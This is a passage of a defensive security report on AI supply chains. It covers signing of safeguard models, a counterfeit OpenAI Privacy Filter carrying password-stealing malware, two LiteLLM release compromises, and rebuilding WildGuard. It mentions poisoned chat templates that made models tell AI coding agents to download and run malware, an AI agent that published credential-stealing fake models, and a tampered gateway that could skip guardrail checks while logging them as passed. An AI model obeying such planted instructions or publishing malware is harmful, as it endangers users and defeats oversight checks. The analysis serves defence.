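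The certificate may not extend to the safeguard either. Gauthier and Leist say it covers the Granite language models, and they introduce Granite Guardian afterward as an additional layer of protection. Guardian is a language model that IBM built on a Granite base model, so some of the certified procedures probably apply to its development. A customer who wants to rely on this should ask IBM for the certificate's exact scope.

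### NVIDIA's catalog and Kaggle's experiment

NVIDIA signs models on a larger scale. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Each signed model's page has a "Signed" badge, and a command lists which models have signed versions. As of August 2025, a separate NVIDIA security document was more cautious, saying that the company had started signing models and aimed eventually to sign them all. Both statements could be true if the catalog still contained unsigned models that were older or from other publishers. Because coverage may be incomplete, it is safer to check the badge for the particular version.

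NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature comes from NVIDIA, which signs models just before publishing them. It proves that a user has the copy NVIDIA released, but not that this copy matches Meta's original. To show that, NVIDIA would have to check a signature from Meta and pass on the evidence.

Users need NVIDIA's public certificate to verify the signatures, but it comes from the same catalog service as the signatures and the models. An intruder who controlled that service could try to replace all three. A company can protect itself by saving the certificate, confirming it through another channel, and using the saved copy from then on. IBM's arrangement is stronger in this respect because the model, the root certificate and the fingerprints come from three different sites.

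Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried to make signing effortless. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload. Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore, obtains the short-lived certificate and stores the signature with the model. It also checks the signature and shows visitors the result. Access controls decide who may sign for an organization. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but calls the work an experiment, so it doesn't show that every model on Kaggle is signed.

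Automatic signing would remove most of the effort that deters small developers. But users would have to trust the hub more, since a compromised hub could sign in any user's name. Signing at upload also wouldn't reveal earlier tampering, because the hub would sign a model even if an insider had changed it after training. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication, so that anyone can compare the two.

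OpenSSF expects signatures to let users tell whether a model comes from Meta or from an account imitating it, but this works only for users who check the name closely. An impostor who registers a similar name, as happened with the fake OpenAI filter in the next section, can obtain a valid signature for that account.

### From signed files to signed claims

A signature like IBM's or NVIDIA's addresses the question "Is this file the one they published?" The Coalition for Secure AI wants makers to sign answers to the other questions as well. It proposes three levels of maturity, each shown here with an example statement that a maker of prompt classifiers might sign.

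| Level | What the maker signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The hashes of the model's files | "These three files are our release." |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and other inputs it depends on | "We fine-tuned it from the base model with this hash." |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Detailed claims that software can read, about the development process, the data and the tests | "It caught 90 percent of the harmful prompts in this test set." |

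At the second level, IBM could sign a statement that it made Guardian 4.1 from one specific copy of granite-4.1-8b. If someone later found a backdoor in that copy, customers could search for every model derived from it. The third level would allow automatic decisions. For example, a bank's software could block any classifier from starting if its maker had not signed a test result above a certain score, or if its signed list of training data included a dataset the bank distrusts.

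Nothing in this scheme stops a maker from signing a false statement. The coalition accepts this and relies on reputation. Users decide whose claims to believe, and they trust a maker less when one of its claims turns out to be false. This deters IBM, which has customers to lose, but has little effect on a developer who publishes one filter from an anonymous account. Even so, a signature ties the exact wording of a statement to a specific file, so the maker cannot quietly revise a test score after a complaint.

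Anyone can sign a claim about a model, including its critics. Falcons AI could sign its claim of 98 percent accuracy for *nsfw_image_detection*, and Panchal and colleagues could sign the 59 percent they measured on harder images, with both claims tied to the same file hash. A website choosing a filter would then see both results and know that they refer to the same file.

The coalition's paper overstates what signing can do. It says that tools to enforce integrity and track a model's lineage make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. This does not follow. A signature may clear a producer if someone else altered the model, but if the signed model is faulty, the signature is good evidence of who released it. The paper also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, which is true only for users who check the signature.

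The software also lagged behind the plan when the coalition published its paper in September 2025. The OMS format can hold extra fields, but support for signed provenance claims was still an aim for future releases. Developers could practically sign a model's files at that point, but needed more custom work to sign claims about its provenance.

### Signatures that nobody checks

A signature protects users only if a program checks it. Hugging Face's page for granite-4.1-8b gives two lines of code that load the model by name without verifying the signature, which is in the same repository. The quick-start code in IBM's documentation for Guardian also loads the model by name. Most people who copy such examples will never learn whether the files are signed, and an intruder who replaced the weights could leave the signature file unchanged.

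Users who verify a model can easily end up running a different copy. If a developer verifies a folder but her application loads the model by name, the application may fetch a newer version she has not checked. Loading the model from the verified folder avoids this. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before the software loads the model into memory.

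NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, has a similar gap. It automatically compares the files it downloads with checksums, which are hashes that reveal damaged files, but users have to check the signature separately. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find the model's 64-character profile identifier, look up the matching version in a file inside the software, download the model, the signature and the certificate, and run the check. This download is a second copy of the model, so a successful result shows that the catalog's copy is genuine, but the copy NIM is running has passed only the checksum test.

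Building the check into the tools that put models into service would be better. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models inside Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. A bank could use this kind of check to keep an altered prompt classifier from starting. It would have to decide in advance whether the chatbot should then stop, since running without the classifier is less safe. Model hubs can check signatures too. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, observed that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one its makers had trained.

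Evidence on how many models have usable signatures is thin and mostly predates OMS. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software, measuring how many packages had signatures and how many of those signatures were sound, meaning that an outsider could verify them. Only 20.2 percent of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 50.2 percent on PyPI (Python packages), 68.5 percent on Maven (Java packages) and 100 percent on DockerHub (ready-to-run software images). Common reasons for failure include missing or expired public keys.

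These percentages describe only the signatures that existed, not the share of models that had one. Hugging Face's signatures also covered less than OMS signatures do. Developers signed individual changes to a repository, and there could be unsigned changes between the signed ones, so even a valid signature did not verify the complete set of files.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked at what leads developers to sign. Maven required signatures and had them on nearly every package, while signing on PyPI declined after the registry gave it less emphasis. DockerHub, the only registry with dedicated signing tools, was also the only one with no faulty signatures. News of major attacks and new standards that recommended signing had no visible effect. Developers who had signed a package once usually kept doing so. The four registries differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that rules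 and tools caused these differences, though that explanation is plausible. The results suggest that Hugging Face could increase signing more by signing uploads automatically, or by requiring signatures for its most downloaded safeguards, than by publishing advice.

There is even less evidence about users. IBM and NVIDIA publish instructions for verifying their models, but neither reports how many people follow them. Both could get some evidence from their own servers. NVIDIA's signatures, for example, are separate downloads, so the company could compare signature downloads with model downloads. The result would be an upper limit on how many users verify, since some people who download a signature never check it.

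## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter of May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a safeguard model that finds personal data in text so that other software can mask it. About two weeks later, a counterfeit that installed password-stealing software topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. Its makers had copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word, so the case is a good test of whether model cards, bills of materials and signatures protect users from impostors.

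The genuine model labels eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It can run on a laptop, so a bank could mask card numbers before any text leaves its computers. OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96 percent on PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark. On more specialized text, OpenAI raised the score from 54 to 96 percent by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of similar data. The filter can mask too much. In the announcement's sample email, it hides a product's launch date, although the model card by OpenAI (2026) defines a private date as one that identifies a private person.

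OpenAI describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public and synthetic text. A model from the GPT-5 family labeled the public data that had no labels. Ai4Privacy, which made the benchmark, pointed out in *Add data attribution section for AI transparency* that the card on Hugging Face listed no datasets. The documentation for even the genuine filter therefore leaves some of an auditor's questions unanswered.

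### A copied card with new instructions

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository imitating the genuine openai/privacy-filter. The attackers may have chosen "Open-OSS" to recall OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake repository's model card linked to the PDF of OpenAI's real model card. It differed from the original only in telling users to download the whole repository and run a start script.

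The script first printed fake training output as a distraction. On Windows, it then fetched and ran a program that collected passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers. On Macs and Linux computers, this step failed silently. The attackers gave the function that fetched the malicious command a name that suggested it checked file integrity.

The repository reached first place with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Some of the downloads probably came from the attackers too, according to heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how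 many people ran the script.

HiddenLayer also found nearly identical code in six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24. These used the names of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so the attackers probably chose names that would attract downloads and had no special interest in safety components. Hugging Face removed the fake filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had already run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

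### Documents that an impostor can copy

The copied parts of the card were as accurate as the original, but they described OpenAI's model and did not show who had uploaded the files. A copied card is not a sign of fraud, because OpenAI's license lets anyone redistribute the model and other accounts host copies with the same card. One such copy is Hugging Face's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* page from August 2026, and there is no evidence that it is malicious.

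The attackers could have copied an AIBOM just as easily. If it had listed a hash for every file, a program could have compared the list with the repository and found that the start script was missing from the list, unless the attackers had added an entry for it. That entry would have revealed little, because the script downloaded the harmful program from elsewhere after it started. The attackers could replace that program without changing the repository, so every hash would still have matched.

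Signed test results are similarly limited, because an attestation that links a score to the hash of OpenAI's weights remains valid for any exact copy of those weights. An impostor could therefore distribute a malicious script alongside the real model and its genuine test result.

### The signature on the genuine filter

OpenAI signed its *privacy-filter*. The file list includes a signature file, model.sig, but neither the announcement nor the model card on Hugging Face mentions it. Few users would know they could check it, and those who tried would have to work out whose signature to expect.

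Anyone can read the signature's contents in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from openai/privacy-filter*. The certificate, from April 21, 2026, identifies the signer by an employee's openai.com address rather than a company account. The address belongs to Mihai Maruseac, an OpenAI engineer who also leads the OpenSSF group on AI security, and he signed in through GitHub. A user who expected "OpenAI" would need to know that this particular employee signed the release.

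The signature also covers only four files, all in a subfolder named "original". It does not cover the weights in the main folder, which the sample Python code loads, or the versions for web browsers. The check can succeed only on the subfolder. Running it on the whole repository would produce an error even for the genuine model, because the main folder's weights and configuration differ from the signed ones.

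An impostor could exploit this gap because the signature file comes with every copy of the repository. A counterfeit could include the four signed files unchanged and add a malicious script in the main folder. A careful user who checked the subfolder and named the correct signer would see the verification succeed. It is not known whether Open-OSS included OpenAI's signature. A signature over the entire repository would have closed this gap, provided the checking program rejected extra files.

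### Linking a publisher's name to a signer

Open-OSS could instead have signed all its files, including the script, with its own account. OpenSSF's verification command requires the user to specify the expected signer, but a user who copied the command from the fake's model card would have entered the attackers' account and received a success message.

The publisher should therefore name the signer somewhere an impostor cannot edit. IBM does this on its own website for its Granite models. It gives the address of a role, not a person, so it can keep using the address when employees leave. OpenAI could add one sentence to its announcement with the signer's address, the login service and the folder the signature covers. An attacker would then have to compromise OpenAI's website as well as imitate the model.

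Model hubs could check signatures for users. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac describes a "verified" badge for models whose signature the hub has checked, similar to Kaggle's prototype. The badge would have to show who signed the model, because Open-OSS could also have received a badge that required only a valid signature. A better design would let each organization register its signers with the hub, which would award the badge only if one of them had signed the files.

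### Badges, links and warnings

Hugging Face already verified organizations when the fake appeared. Once an organization proves that it controls a web domain, its page shows a "Verified" label with the domain, as Hugging Face's own page did in May 2026. Open-OSS could not have proved control of openai.com. But users have to notice that the label is missing, and many real organizations have lacked one. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organizations on the site, about 3 percent, were verified. That share may have changed since, but a missing label is a weak warning when most honest publishers don't have one.

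The label also doesn't help software that downloads models automatically. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* observes that a program that fetches a model by name gets no indication of whether the organization is verified.

OpenAI's announcement already provided the simplest protection, a link to the genuine repository, so anyone who started there reached the right files. A link from a repository to OpenAI did not show that the repository was genuine, because the fake had one too. The announcement's link could not protect people who found the fake in the trending list, and the attackers' effort to inflate its popularity suggests that they were targeting these people. Hugging Face could make this tactic harder by discounting likes from accounts with obviously generated names when it ranks repositories.

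A warning about lookalike names might have reached those users, but a spelling check would probably have missed this one because "Open-OSS" is too different from "openai" to look like a typing error. The model name, "privacy-filter", was identical to the original, but warning about every repeated model name would also flag harmless copies. It would be more useful to compare the repositories' contents. If a new repository has nearly the same card as a well-known model but adds a script that the original lacks, the hub could show visitors the difference and link to the original.

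### Download rules and safer formats

Companies can also restrict what their employees install. A bank could keep a list of approved models, each with its account name and exact version, and have its download tool refuse everything else. The account name alone is not enough. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that attackers can register an abandoned account name and recreate a deleted model's path, so a program that relies on the name may download the attackers' files. If the program also specified the exact version, the download would fail.

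Maruseac suggests that programs that load and run models, such as PyTorch, could one day check signatures and stop if the check fails. This would protect users who never check signatures themselves, but it would not have stopped Open-OSS, because its victims ran the start script directly, before any such program could check the model. A bank's approved list has the same weakness if employees can download a repository in a browser and run the code in it.

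The genuine filter stores its weights in formats meant to hold a model, not a program, and it needs no start script. OpenAI's page shows how to load it with a few lines of standard code. The fake's instruction to run a script was therefore the clearest warning sign. A company could reasonably reject any classifier that needs such a script, but it would have to allow exceptions, each with a code review, because some models have new designs that require custom code.

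Avoiding scripts still leaves some risk, because an attacker can use the chat template inside a model file instead. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that users had downloaded five models with harmful templates 2,428 times by late November. Some of the templates made the model tell AI coding agents to download and run malicious software. A rule that blocked only separate script files would have allowed all five models.

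### Impersonation since May

Impostors have kept using Hugging Face. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small versions of the Qwen2 language model. They had more than 32,000 downloads in total, though this doesn't show how many servers they infected. The attack worked only if users switched on a setting that lets a model's own Python code run. Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the harmful code. Hugging Face deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

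In another case, in November, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories on the same day that an AI agent began publishing fake models that stole login details, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The JFrog researchers who found them saw no sign of real victims. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counted 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host small applications) promoting fake video game cheats.

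Wider use of signatures would make impersonation harder, but in July 2026 Maruseac said that hubs and model-loading tools in general still had to add support. Some fakes would be easy to catch without cryptography. The most downloaded Qwen2 impostor contained no model, and neither did one of the November uploads, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. A hub could check whether a repository listed as a model contains weights and, if it doesn't, keep it out of search results and trending lists until a person has looked at it.

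## LiteLLM's two malicious releases of 2026

The makers of the fake Privacy Filter had to publish from their own account, which a careful user could have noticed. Attackers who targeted LiteLLM, the AI gateway in the bank example, published malware under the project's real name twice in 2026. In March they uploaded it with a stolen credential, and in October they had the company's own release system build it.

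LiteLLM is a gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 AI models. According to its *v1.83.3-stable* release notes, each team in a company can attach and manage its own safety checks, which LiteLLM calls guardrails. The gateway controls whether a check runs, what text it receives and how its result is used. An altered gateway could therefore skip a prompt classifier and log that the prompt had passed, even though every hash and signature on the classifier remained valid.

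Both attacks stole credentials and were not aimed at guardrails. A gateway holds many credentials because it stores the keys to a company's accounts with AI providers. But the malware in both attacks also let the attackers run further programs on infected machines, so they could have tampered with the guardrails there.

### March: a security scanner and a stolen token

LiteLLM checked its code with Trivy, a widely used open-source security scanner. On March 19, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system to point to malicious code. A tag is a label that maintainers can move to different code, so developers who requested an old, trusted version by its tag received the malicious one.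 The malware collected credentials from the build systems where it ran, and the attackers used these to compromise more projects.

LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses that turned this into a compromise of LiteLLM itself. The build system did not pin Trivy to a known version. It ran the scan in the same environment as the steps that published releases. That environment also held long-lived credentials for PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, even though the scanner did not need them.

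On March 24, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* notes that neither version had a matching release on GitHub. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the package's gateway, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malware kept launching copies of itself until one developer's computer ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The developer investigated and published his findings. Without the bug, the malicious releases might have stayed available for longer.

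### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 UTC, and counted 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry blocked further downloads, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The shorter timelines conflict with PyPI's account because they place the quarantine more than half an hour before PyPI received its first report, which came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

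PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, and its numbers are consistent with each other. LiteLLM usually has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate, which is plausible if many users automatically fetch the newest version. Over 46 minutes, they would come to about 2,600 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions combined. FutureSearch's count may be right for the minutes it covers, but it probably covers too short a period.

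A company checking its own logs should use a wider window than any of these. LiteLLM tells users to treat installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as possibly affected. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00.

The download counts include repeated installs by automated systems, so they do not show how many organizations lost credentials. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August that the number might exceed 2,500, in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

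### Why the official Docker image was safe in March

Many companies run LiteLLM from a Docker image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built its official image from a list of exact dependency versions, and the image did not use the compromised packages on PyPI. Users of that image therefore kept running the same code throughout the attack.

Developers who installed LiteLLM from PyPI were much more exposed, often without knowing they used it. FutureSearch found 2,337 other PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88 percent) had version requirements that allowed at least one of the malicious versions. Most of them specified only a minimum version or none, so a fresh installation during the attack would normally have fetched the newest release.

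The Docker users were also lucky that the attackers did not replace the image itself. Dholakia and Jaff list credentials for publishing Docker images among the secrets in the shared environment, and pinning the image's dependencies to exact versions would not have protected users from a replaced image.

### Trusted Publishing and the spring hardening

LiteLLM responded by replacing its credentials, pausing releases and hiring Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. It also checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against the source code on GitHub and published their hashes. On March 30 it introduced a new build system that ran tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

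LiteLLM also adopted Trusted Publishing, PyPI's alternative to long-lived upload tokens. A project registers the workflow, a set of automated steps on GitHub or a similar service, that is allowed to publish it. When that workflow runs, the service confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived credential. Malware in a separate scanning step would have no permanent token to steal. PyPI can also publish a signed attestation with the package, so users can notice when a release did not come from the usual workflow.

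FutureSearch concluded that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack. This is probably right, provided that LiteLLM had also deleted its old token and kept the scanner out of the publishing workflow. FutureSearch acknowledged that the attackers would then have had to compromise the workflow itself, which an attacker did seven months later.

### October: the pipeline builds the malware

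*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's root cause analysis of October 23, traces the second attack to a configuration file that the company accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it. It still worked when the attacker used it on October 10, four and a half months later.

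The tool proposed code changes on GitHub, which a restricted account could have done, but LiteLLM had given the tool a token from the account of its GitHub organization's owner. The attacker took this token, gained full control of every repository, and used that access to collect two engineers' tokens.

The repository that manages releases accepted changes only with the approval of a small group, and at first the attacker could not get a change approved. But the owner's token had permission to turn this requirement off. The attacker then changed the release process so that it took LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository.

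A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had enough tokens to act as both. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces.

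Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images remained until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

Docker users were exposed this time. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images, so a server that fetched "main-stable" during those hours received the malware. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

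*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials, so a company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys may have been too late.

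An outside audit had not prevented any of this. On September 8, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company's security controls worked over a past period. By then the exposed key had been usable for more than three months. The audit may not have covered the experimental tool, and auditors usually test a sample of controls, so the report could have been accurate without giving customers any information about this key.

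### A genuine signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images after March. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to confirm that a release came from the company, even if a thief had stolen registry passwords. This would have worked against a thief who had only those passwords, because the malicious image would have had no valid signature.

In October, however, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, as the company puts it. A user who verified the signature would have correctly confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but would not have learned that an attacker had made the pipeline build malware.

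After the attack, LiteLLM had to assume that its signing key was stolen, and it introduced a new one on October 23 through a change on GitHub, where an attacker had just controlled the company's account. In an update on October 30, LiteLLM said that the change "now shows as verified". Until then, users apparently had little besides the company's word to distinguish a genuine replacement key from a planted one. On October 30 LiteLLM also published the new key's fingerprint and a separate post on why the spring hardening had failed and what it was changing.

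LiteLLM has used keyless signing since version 1.111.0-dev.3 in mid-November. This Sigstore method uses short-lived keys and a public log. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users should expect a signature from one particular GitHub release workflow rather than from a stored key.

Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October attack. The expected signer is a workflow in the project's release repository, the kind of repository the attacker had altered, so a malicious release could have been signed with the expected identity. However, LiteLLM could use the public log to set an alarm for any signature that does not match a planned release, which might have shortened the 80 minutes before anyone noticed the attack. The alarm would have to run outside the company's GitHub account so that the attacker could not turn it off.

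A second approval outside GitHub would be stronger. For example, a release manager could inspect each finished package and sign it with a key on a hardware device, and users could refuse any release without that signature. The owner's GitHub token would not have been enough to produce that signature. But LiteLLM releases new versions often, and a manager who approves several a week without looking closely adds little protection.

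### What SLSA's build levels cover

A build attestation gives users more to check than a signature on the finished file. SLSA, the graded standard for such records, has three build levels above Level 0, which requires nothing:

- Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. The maker could still forge it or write it carelessly.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, so that the maker cannot easily change it afterward.
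- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing keys away from the build steps that a project defines.

If LiteLLM had routinely published such records before March, the two malicious versions would have stood out because they had none. A company could then have configured its installation software to reject any LiteLLM package without a valid record from the usual workflow. Ordinary installation from PyPI does not require a record, so the records protect only users who add that requirement themselves.

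Even SLSA Level 3 would not have blocked the October release. It protects a build from outside interference, but the instructions for this build came from authorized accounts. The code, however, came from the wrong repository. If the build record had named that repository, a user who accepted only code from LiteLLM's official one could have rejected the package. But the SLSA specification does not guarantee that the record lists everything a build downloads, so the record might have named only the release workflow, which looked normal.

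SLSA also has a source track, which covers how a project controls changes to its code. The track's highest level requires two people to agree on each change. A rule that accepted any two engineers would have been weak against this attacker, because someone with stolen tokens can give both approvals. LiteLLM's release repository limited approval to a smaller group, which worked better until the attacker used the owner's token to override it.

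### Pinning by hash, and when to update

Users can protect themselves without relying on LiteLLM's pipeline by pinning the version they install, most safely by its hash. A lock file lists every package an application needs, including indirect dependencies, with the hash of each file, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. PyPI warns that the common command pip freeze is not enough, because it records version numbers but not hashes.

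The same applies to Docker images and build tools. A tag such as "main-stable" can move to a new image at any time, as it did in October, while a hash always refers to the same bytes. Developers who used Trivy's add-on by tag received malicious code when the attackers moved the tags in March, but those who had pinned the hash of an earlier safe version did not.

Pinning a dependency protects a project only until someone updates the pin. A developer who updated the lock file at noon on March 24 could have recorded the malicious version's hash, and every later install from that lock file would have used the malicious file. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that ignores packages published within a recent period, such as the last three days. Both LiteLLM attacks ended within hours, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided them. A cooldown works partly because other people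 install new versions sooner and notice problems. If everyone waited three days, some malware would take longer to find, though security companies also scan new packages without using them.

Staying on an old version is dangerous too. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it released a verified version. In April, it disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked users' keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6. A bank that pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated would have avoided the malware but been exposed to this flaw. PyPI suggests combining a cooldown with a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through immediately.

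In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry where organizations can get fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does. This is meant to prevent attackers from studying a fix while most users still lack it. However, auditors and other outsiders cannot compare a private release with public source code until LiteLLM publishes the fix.

### Which controls would have helped

The table applies each control to the two attacks. "Prevents" means the control would have stopped the attack or kept the malware away from users who applied the control. "Detects" means the control would have revealed a problem, which protects users only if they check before installing.

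| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Users pin LiteLLM by hash | Prevents, if the pin is older than the attack | Prevents, if the pin is older than the attack |
| Users wait three days before updating | Prevents | Prevents |
| LiteLLM pins its build tools by hash | Prevents, if the pinned Trivy was safe | No effect |
| LiteLLM keeps publishing credentials away from other build steps | Prevents | No effect on the owner's token |
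| LiteLLM revokes exposed keys promptly | Helps clean up | Prevents |
| LiteLLM gives internal tools only limited access | No effect | Probably prevents |
| Trusted Publishing | Prevents, if the old upload token no longer works | No effect |
| Separate device must approve each release | No effect, because the upload bypassed the pipeline | Delays; the owner's token could remove the rule |
| Signature by the release pipeline | Detects, if users require one | No effect |
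| Build attestation | Detects, if users require one | Detects only if it names the source repository and users check it |
| Public log of signatures | No effect, because the attackers signed nothing | Detects, if LiteLLM watches for unexpected entries |
| SBOM | Helps clean up | Helps clean up |
| Independent rebuilding | Detects | Detects, if the rebuilder starts from the official source |

These are judgments about how the controls would have worked against these particular attackers, who might have found another way in. Still, most of the controls that would have prevented the October attack are routine security practices, and LiteLLM could have stopped it by revoking one key.

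An SBOM could not have prevented either attack. Trivy would not normally appear in LiteLLM's SBOM, because it was a tool in the build system and not part of the finished software. An accurate SBOM for the bank's chatbot would have listed LiteLLM 1.107.0, from its usual supplier. But once the attack became public, the bank could have searched its SBOMs for that version, including in programs where LiteLLM was an indirect dependency.

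Datadog Security Labs warns that returning to an older version of LiteLLM is not enough, because the malware may have left a backdoor and the attackers still have the stolen credentials. An SBOM does not list the passwords and keys on each machine, so the bank would need a separate record of them to know which to replace.

Independent rebuilding is the only control in the table that compares the finished package with the source code. In March, an outsider trying to rebuild the two versions would have found no official source for them. In October, a rebuild from LiteLLM's official repository would have produced a different file from the one on PyPI. But the rebuilder would have had to choose that repository herself, because following the altered release instructions would have reproduced the malware.

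LiteLLM's check of its earlier releases was a simpler version of this. Most of LiteLLM was then written in Python, which developers usually distribute as readable text, so much of the comparison could be made file by file. The company has since moved parts of the gateway to Rust, which is compiled into machine code before release. The malware in version 1.107.0 was also compiled. Outsiders can check compiled parts this way only if LiteLLM makes its builds reproducible.

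## Rebuilding a safeguard model from its published inputs

In principle, an auditor could check a safeguard model by rebuilding it, as with a software package. She would repeat the training on the published data and compare her weights with the maker's. A match would show that the weights came only from the data the maker lists, which a signed list of datasets cannot show.

WildGuard is a good test case because its makers published much more than most do. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released it in 2024 with researchers from two universities. The model takes a prompt and an answer and classifies whether each is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes the training, and Ai2 published both the weights and the training data. Anyone who fills in a form and accepts the terms on Ai2's *wildguard* page gets the weights automatically.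 In August 2026, Mozilla.ai's page *wild guard* still documented support for the model in a library of guardrails.

### What a stranger would need to retrain WildGuard

Ai2 made WildGuard by fine-tuning a base model from the French company Mistral AI. The table lists what someone else would need to repeat this and shows whether Ai2's paper and pages supply it. GPUs are the processors that do most AI training.

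| Input | Published? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, without an exact revision | Mistral-7B-v0.3, about 7 billion parameters |
| Training data | Yes, without an exact version | 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with answers |
| Order of the data | No | |
| Input format | Yes | Fixed instructions around each prompt and answer |
| Training code | Partly | Ai2's open-instruct code, without the revision |
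| Training settings | Mostly | 128 examples per update, two passes over the data, learning rate 0.000002; optimizer and numerical precision missing |
| Library versions | No | |
| Random seed | No | |
| Hardware | Yes | Four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, about five hours |
| Final weights, for comparison | Yes | 14.5 gigabytes |

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices. In fine-tuning, the most important such choice is usually the order of the training examples. At 128 examples per update, two passes over WildGuard's data take about 1,356 updates. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a different order leads to different final weights. An auditor could guess the seed, starting with popular choices such as 42, but each attempt would take five hours. Even the right seed would not help if her version of the library shuffled the data differently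 from the original.

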